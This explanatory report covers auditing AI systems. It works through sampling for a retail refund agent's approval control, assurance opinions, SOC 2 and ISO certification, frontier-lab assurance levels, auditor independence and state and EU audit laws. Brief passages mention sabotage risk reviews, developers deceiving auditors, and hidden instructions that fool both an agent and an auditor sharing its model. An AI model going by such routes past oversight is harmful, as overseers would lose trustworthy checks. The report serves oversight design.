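If the control failed for 5% of payments, each randomly chosen payment would have a 95% chance of being in order, and the chance that all 59 payments in the sample were in order would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the auditor finds no exceptions, the retailer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the control failed for fewer than 5% of payments. A sample of 58 would be too small because the chance would be 5.1%, and 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

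Suppose the auditor finds one exception, a €1,150 refund that was paid at 11:20 on 19 August but not approved until 19:05. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 5% to 7.8%. Testing another 34 payments, for a total of 93, would bring the limit back just below 5% if the auditor found no more exceptions. But if the auditor always extended the sample after one exception, a control with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of 4.8%.

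If a control fails for only 1% of payments, a sample of 59 payments still has about a 45% chance of containing at least one exception, so one exception doesn't prove that the control is poor. The auditor will learn more by finding what caused the exception.

The approval queue was out of service for most of 19 August. An engineer switched the payment agent to an emergency mode that didn't require approval codes, and employees approved the payments that evening. The retailer's description of its system didn't mention this mode. The auditor compares the payment and approval times for all 3,000 payments and finds 22 late approvals, all from that day. The random sample had only about a 35% chance of including any of them.

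Software can compare every payment in minutes, so the auditor should run that comparison first and use the sample for work that needs a person, such as reading the claims to judge whether the employee had good reason to approve them.

### When 5% is far too loose

Five per cent of 3,000 payments is 150. That may be tolerable for a missing signature on a small refund, but not for a control that stops the agent from sending the whole customer database to a stranger. The sample needed to support a stricter limit grows quickly:

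| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no exceptions | Failures per million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 10 |

Even 300,000 clean cases are evidence only about the kinds of requests in the sample. An attacker looks for a request that gets past the control, and ordinary customers may never have sent one like it. For rare catastrophic failures, the auditor needs to attack the control and examine whether its design makes the failure impossible. For example, if the agent's account lacks permission to read the whole database, the retailer depends much less on the agent's behaviour.

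### Findings, the reply and the opinion

The auditor writes up each finding with its consequences and a recommendation, and the operator replies. In an invented example by Gomez and colleagues, an operator's routine deletion removed conversation records before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditor recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days, and management's reply includes a deadline.

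Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions at set points. Auditors should document the replies, and arbitrators could settle remaining disputes. Suppose the retailer objects that employees eventually approved all 22 payments. The auditor keeps the finding, because the claim is about "prior approval", and includes the objection in the report. The retailer also promises that by 30 November the emergency mode will hold large payments, and someone still has to check in December that it does.

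The retailer must also sign a statement that it has given the auditor all the relevant information it knows of. Because the retailer omitted the emergency mode, the auditor has reason to question that statement. If the statement seems unreliable, the IAASB requires the auditor to reconsider the retailer's other statements and evidence.

The conclusion can take four forms:

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
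|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The claim is correct in all material respects | All 3,000 payments had prior approval |
| Qualified | A material problem is limited in extent | The claim is correct except for 22 payments on 19 August |
| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | The rule failed across many types of payment |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | The bank's list never arrived |

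The insurer would receive a qualified conclusion. The report also has to state the criteria, the level of assurance, the work done and any significant limits of the measurements. Brundage and colleagues would also have it state what the audit excluded and why, including any refusal of access. They suggest that the board receive the full report and that the company publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

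### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Business customers often ask their suppliers for more standardised documents, such as a SOC 2 report. This report follows a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and covers a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, a Type I report assesses the design of these controls at one point in time. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of at least three months, usually six to twelve.

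For a Type I report, the auditor looks at a single instance of each control, according to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*. For a Type II report, the auditor randomly samples cases from the whole period, and the company can't choose them. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of sampling former employees to check that the company revoked their access. A Type I report dated 30 September on the retailer would probably have missed the events of 19 August, while a Type II report might have found them.

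Neither type is designed to assess how well a model behaves. The audit firm Schellman acknowledges that the SOC 2 criteria don't fully cover AI-specific risks. The website State of AI quotes another firm, Linford & Co, as saying that auditors can provide reasonable assurance on the controls around AI but not on its output. This claim is too broad for countable results, such as unapproved payments, but more convincing for open-ended answers, where a SOC 2 auditor may confirm that the company tested for bias without judging whether the results were fair.

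The AICPA is taking comments on proposed updates to the criteria until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and has also partnered on a separate assurance certification for AI systems and agents. KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such management systems. These requirements cover the certifiers' competence and procedures, so meeting them doesn't mean a certifier has tested a client's model.

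In *AI Certification* (2024), Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's accreditation body contrast management-system certification with product certification, in which a certifier examines the AI system itself and may test its data and model. They found that certifiers lacked agreed measures and limits for properties such as bias and robustness, so they called management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models whose behaviour is hard to predict.

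Such a certificate is a weak basis for trusting a particular control. The retailer could have held one throughout March while paying 40 goodwill credits without approval, as long as it had a working process for finding and correcting such faults. The insurer therefore needs to check what each document covers:

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open about the model |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 report, limited assurance | A stated claim, with less testing | Problems that the lighter work missed, and behaviour outside the claim |
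| ISAE 3000 report, reasonable assurance | A stated claim, with more evidence | Behaviour outside the claim or period |
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of controls on one date | Whether the controls kept working, and whether the answers are good |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of controls over a period | Accuracy, fairness or safety that no tested control measures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages AI | How any particular model behaves |

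### Four levels for frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models present a harder problem than the retailer, because the auditor may have to consider whether the company is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level gives the auditor more access and leaves less to trust. The costs are their rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026:

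| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
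| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, and any system or decision; records of computing use | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

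Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their dates for the top two levels depend on significant early investment, and they describe AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

The levels differ most in what auditors can detect. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but could miss a gap between the company's documents and its actual practice. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, which helps reveal cherry-picked results. An auditor could still miss an undisclosed training run below AAL-3, the level at which auditors can compare the company's known projects with its total computing use. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between rival countries, where each side expects the other to cheat.

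More access also helps auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole company. For example, a developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one with fewer filters. Similarly, if the retailer also has a telephone agent with its own payment tool, a clean report on the refund agent is little evidence that the company handles refunds properly as a whole.

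### When a conclusion expires

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor does not have to carry out further tests after the date of the report, but must respond appropriately to later information that would have changed the report. A reader who wants continuing assurance therefore needs a contract for continuing work.

The scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, with automated checks, reviews after major events and periodic reviews of governance, could work like this for the €500 rule:

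| What the auditor checks | When | When the finding lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Payments against approvals | Every night, by software | The bank's list or a checkpoint fails to arrive for two days |
| The approval rule, model, tools and permissions | After each relevant change | A relevant change goes live without a review |
| Who can approve refunds or change the rule | Once a year | Another team takes over refunds, or the year ends |

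When one part lapses, the insurer needs to know before the next annual report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker for AI developers that lists each company's lead auditor and latest conclusions. The retailer's auditor could keep a simpler status page for the insurer.

Deciding which changes are material is the hard part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for frontier AI, and they warn auditors not to overreact to changes. For the €500 rule, the auditor could use the retailer's own distinction between changes that reopen the audit and changes that only trigger routine tests.

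### Internal audit as a source of evidence

An internal audit department can follow a problem all year, whereas an outside auditor visits for a few weeks. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues set out how frontier developers could create such a department. Its head, the chief audit executive, would report to the board rather than to the teams that build or release models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for providing assurance about how they manage systemic risks.

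The department would examine the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. For example, it could check whether filters block requests for help with cyberattacks, whether monitoring detects the requests that get through, and whether managers considered both results before release. An audit of governance alone may miss that a sensible committee is relying on poor measurements.

Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Permanent staff know the company and can handle its most sensitive material, while specialists add skills the staff lack and some distance from the company. The board would approve a yearly plan, which the audit department would update during the year. If a problem arose suddenly, the department could do a rapid review, which would take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance.

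Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself, but outside auditors can use its work. The IAASB requires them first to evaluate whether the internal audit team's position in the company supports objectivity, its staff are competent, its methods are systematic, and its work is adequate for the purpose.

Suppose the retailer's internal auditors tested 300 payments and found no exceptions. The outside auditor could repeat 30 of those tests, chosen at random. If all 30 results agree, the outside auditor can be 95% confident that the internal auditors misjudged fewer than about 10% of the 300 payments. This is useful evidence, but it is too weak to replace the outside auditor's own sample if the claim allows almost no exceptions.

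Sometimes outside reviewers can't see the underlying evidence. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about the report's assumptions. METR could then judge where the evidence was strong or limited. This arrangement protects secrets, but the conclusion depends on the company answering honestly.

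### Relying on the operator's automated checks

The retailer's own nightly comparison ran 92 times during the review period and never raised an alarm. It runs at 03:10, and by that time on 20 August employees had approved all the previous day's payments. The script checked that each payment had an approval but not that the approval came before the payment, so its results, though correct, didn't support the retailer's claim.

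An auditor can still save a lot of work by testing such a script and then relying on it. Ordinary software applies the same rule every time, so the auditor can test each version once instead of sampling dozens of nights. The test data should include payments with no approval, a late approval, a reused code and an approval for the wrong amount. The auditor then needs the script's hash for each night to confirm that the retailer always ran a tested version.

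This shortcut doesn't work for an AI grader, which the auditor has to check against new human labels after any major change to the grader or the agent.

Gomez and colleagues warn of an "infinite regress", since the tools that check a system need checking themselves. In practice, the auditor can stop at evidence that the operator doesn't control. For the €500 rule, the auditor would get the payment list directly from the bank and the earlier checkpoints from the witnesses. If the retailer exports and emails both, the auditor is again relying on the retailer.

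The auditor also has to examine what happened after each alarm. A script may correctly report ten unapproved payments, but an employee may then mark them all as "known issue". The auditor should trace a sample of these closed alarms to the bank and confirm that nobody had switched off the script or narrowed its scope.

Commercial pressure discourages this kind of care. The Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* reports warnings from accountants that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports may reduce quality and objectivity. An auditor who simply accepts a pass result from the retailer's compliance software has not tested the control or the software.

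To check claims about a model's behaviour, the auditor needs separate tests that the operator hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and record the questions and pass marks before seeing results. Companies would agree not to keep the test material or train on it without consent. Auditors could also put distinctive text in the tests and later check whether a model has learned it.

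## Who audits, who pays and what the law requires

The retailer chose the firm that found the 22 late approvals, agreed the scope with it and would pay its bill. The insurer was relying on the report but had no say in any of this. Most outside audits of AI work this way, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client rather than the people who rely on the report.

Developers of the most capable models have even more control. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that evaluations need data, logs and model access, which the developers hold. Developers therefore largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns.

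### How an auditor loses independence

An audit can lose its independence before it starts if the company being audited chooses the auditor. Suppose five firms differ in how strictly they read "prior approval", and each has a 30% chance of reading it loosely enough to give the retailer a clean report. A retailer assigned a firm at random gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it can ask all five for their readings before choosing, and those readings are independent, it will find at least one willing firm about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), even if every firm is honest.

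*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted evaluators "second-party" because payment itself creates a tie, and reserves "third-party" for evaluators with no conflict of interest. Laws and companies often call both kinds third-party, so readers have to check who hired the evaluator.

The operator can also limit what the auditor sees. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

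Developers can also control what auditors publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI let outside evaluators of GPT-5 publish freely if they had independently tested the released model. Work done before release fell under a confidentiality agreement, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI could therefore edit the findings that came early enough to affect the release.

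Terms have improved since then. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the published report doesn't mark each place where METR left out supporting context. The paper also warns against exit clauses, which let a developer stop publication altogether. If four of ten outside assessments are adverse and developers block three of those four, readers will see one adverse report out of seven and conclude that problems turn up 14% of the time instead of 40%.

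Auditors may also grow too close to the people they audit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with the right to publish and with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also runs a consultancy, told Krywko this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei would let Anthropic redact secrets but not findings that are merely unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redactions to become a political and commercial question. Her concern about capture is reasonable, though an auditor who stays outside will understand less of what goes on. Rotating the embedded staff would probably help, but each new team would need retraining.

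### Grading people, technology and evidence separately

A well-paid outside auditor can still depend on the operator if it runs its checks on the operator's AI model or reads logs the operator can edit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. In the paper, "substrate" means the technical components a system depends on, such as its model, tools, filters and hosting.

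| Grade | People: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what does the auditor's AI share with the audited system? | Evidence: who could alter it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator or the agent reviews itself | The same model, tools and hosting | The audited agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Some tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the model's provider |
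| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates records before anyone commits to them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and the data arrive by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades for people, evidence and substrate. The retailer's auditor would get 2 for people, and 2 for evidence if the witnessed log records are also signed. If the firm then used the refund agent's own model and tools to read the claims, it would get 0 for substrate and therefore 0 overall. Under the protocol, an operator that won't disclose its components can't score above 1 for substrate. The protocol also requires a named person to sign the opinion.

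The low grade for a shared model rests on a calculation borrowed from reliability engineering. A hidden instruction that fools the refund agent will tend to fool another copy of the same model. Suppose the agent and the auditor's model each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. If 90% of each model's misses have a common cause, both will miss at least 9%, no matter how many copies the auditor runs. Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions give these results for faults that the agent has already missed:

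| Substrate grade | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Caught by the auditor's AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 70% | 29 |
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 3 | 5% | 86 |

None of these figures comes from a real audit. The 46% is derived from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. The number of independent votes is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is 9 ÷ 4.52, or about 2. The 5% is the top of the range that an industrial safety standard gives for diverse electronic systems.

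Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches and an outside firm 90%. Under those assumptions, an outside firm using the operator's model family reports 8.9% of the missed faults, while an internal team with entirely separate technology and well-protected records reports 51.6%. They conclude that separate technology can be worth about six times as much as a separate employer. Their conclusion depends heavily on the 60% figure. If managers let the internal team report only 10% of what it caught, it would report 8.6% of the missed faults, slightly less than the outside firm.

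The lowest-grade rule can also rank audits wrongly. The internal team above has an overall grade of 1, but in the model it outperforms an audit graded 2 on every scale, which, for most kinds of fault, surfaces 45.8% of those missed. The protocol therefore requires the auditor to publish all three grades. It also calls for a statement of what each important record covers, because a perfectly protected log can still omit the goodwill credits.

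### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. The retailer's auditor could list every fee it received from the retailer in the past three years, and the insurer could then decide how much to trust the report. But the conflict of interest remains, and a reader who has no other report can do little with the information.

A cooling-off period keeps people from auditing a company they have just left, or from joining one they have just audited. In a small field, this adds to the shortage of qualified auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists its contributors' new jobs. By publication, one had gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the state office that receives incident reports. A two-year ban would have kept such people away from some of the work they know best. Chiodo argues that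 an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse.

Accreditation means that an outside body checks an auditor's competence and impartiality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that kept out unaccredited rivals. The proposal is reasonable anyway, but the value of accreditation depends on its criteria, and certifiers still lack agreed measures for much of what AI systems do. Desai also acknowledges that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive process.

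An overseer would inspect the auditors. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Such inspections can cover the AI tools that auditors use. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

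The body that oversees auditors also needs to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An auditor that answers to such a body may depend less on companies but more on politicians.

The remaining option is to change who pays. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a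 factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. The result may also not carry over to AI audits, because measuring pollution is much easier than judging a language model.

Insurers could pay for AI audits, or a regulator could collect a levy and assign the auditors. The insurer or regulator would then need to know enough to choose a suitable firm, and developers could no longer pick specialists who already understand their systems.

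### What worries the companies

Developers don't generally reject outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls it critical to safety. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, takes a narrower view. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as complementing a company's internal ones "where appropriate", which the companies would decide.

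Companies want to protect their secrets partly for security reasons. An auditor's laptop may hold a list of working attacks on a model, which makes it a target for theft. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that detailed public reports are more likely to expose vulnerabilities than summaries are. Reading rooms and staged disclosure reduce the risk. They slow the auditor down, but they are better than letting the company decide which findings to publish.

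Duplication is also a fair complaint. If three states each required an audit of the same safeguards, a developer might have to explain them to three teams and protect three sets of working papers. One audit that all three states accepted would cost less, but a mistake by that auditor would mislead all of them. A sensible compromise would be to share the evidence and let each authority order extra tests.

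### Illinois: the first state audit duty

Illinois has gone furthest among the US states in requiring AI audits. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The act requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

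| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated ability, including experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety | There is no licence or register of auditors |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the results | The developer chooses and pays the auditor, with no cooling-off period |
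| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | The developer may insist on on-site review and restrict notes and copies; the Act doesn't mention interviews |
| Report | Compliance, material deviations, recommendations, internal controls, methods, staff and conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature | The Act sets no level of assurance |
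| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report | There is no deadline for finishing the audit |

The developer redacts the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, so only the developer and the auditor are sure to see all of it.

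The audit covers compliance with the Act's framework section, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own published safety framework. Suppose a framework allows releasing any model that scores below 90% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The auditor can confirm that a model scored 85% and that the right manager signed the release, even if a safe limit would have been 40%. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's law, objects to audits that check only compliance. It argues that auditors should also repeat the developer's capability tests and attack its safeguards.

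A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their second assurance level to cost. The fine alone may therefore not be enough to make a developer hire a thorough auditor, though the publicity might be.

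To avoid duplicated work, Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law instead of the state's Act if the federal law sets equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits. The Act also charges each large developer a proportionate share of the cost of administering it. Legislators could use the same mechanism to fund a common pool for paying auditors.

### California, New York and Congress

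California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to hire auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois audit duty as unique among the three states. Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They say the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

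According to CIO Dive, California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one bill on how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. As CIO Dive describes them, both bills concern who may audit and how, rather than who must undergo an audit.

At the federal level, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, dated 2 June. Its first title covers frontier AI. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed legislation.

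### The White House accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. The accord of 29 September commits its signatories to monitor their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review the results. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committees to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the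 auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The dates are awkward because a company can hire an auditor a month before its standards exist. An auditor hired that early could push for standards specific enough to test, but could also help write them and then judge the result. Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

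### Conformity assessment in the EU

In the EU, Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on the market. For most uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, the provider assesses its own system. If the bank built its own credit model, it would need no outside auditor under this article. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body, an outside certifier designated by a national authority, unless they fully apply harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

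Ghanem and Al-Bander give self-assessment a 1 for people and assessment by a notified body a 3. The 3 seems generous, because the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which fits their description of grade 2. Supervision by the national authority is an advantage, but it doesn't remove the commercial tie. They also note that Article 43 doesn't address shared technology. The article applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

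### Do mandated audits work?

New York City has the longest experience with a mandatory AI audit. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

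Few employers have published audit reports. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 reports. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

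The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city also relied largely on complaints, but applicants seldom complain if they don't know that software rejected them. This is good evidence that a mandate achieves little without active enforcement, but weak evidence about what the audits would have achieved if employers had carried them out.

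The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of these problems. It requires annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes the list of companies covered, so companies can't decide for themselves that they are exempt. An auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and must not audit it for more than ten years in a row. If the audit opinion is less than fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations, or why it won't. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or $30 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

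The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and they give outsiders far more to read than New York's summaries do. Their effect on the platforms is harder to establish because every company of that size must undergo an audit, which leaves no comparison group. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed an investigation it opened before any of the reports existed. The platforms still choose and pay their auditors.

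Companies may not act on published findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh and colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. The share that companies ignored could be well below 86%, because they may have fixed other problems without saying so. Casper also co-wrote the proposal for stronger audits by Brundage and colleagues, and so has a position in the debate.

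The study covers evaluations by governments, academics and independent groups, most of which had no power to demand an answer. Supporters of outside scrutiny can explain the results by pointing out that AI evaluators mostly lack the formal powers other industries give their overseers to demand access, repairs and follow-up checks. This seems more convincing than the critics' reading, that outside scrutiny changes little, given how New York's weakly enforced law turned out, but nobody has yet tested those powers on frontier AI.

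The Illinois Act requires auditors to recommend improvements where they find material deviations, but the developer doesn't have to reply to the recommendations or say when it will carry them out. A developer could publish the same deviation and advice two years in a row, and the state's attorney general would then have to decide whether to sue.
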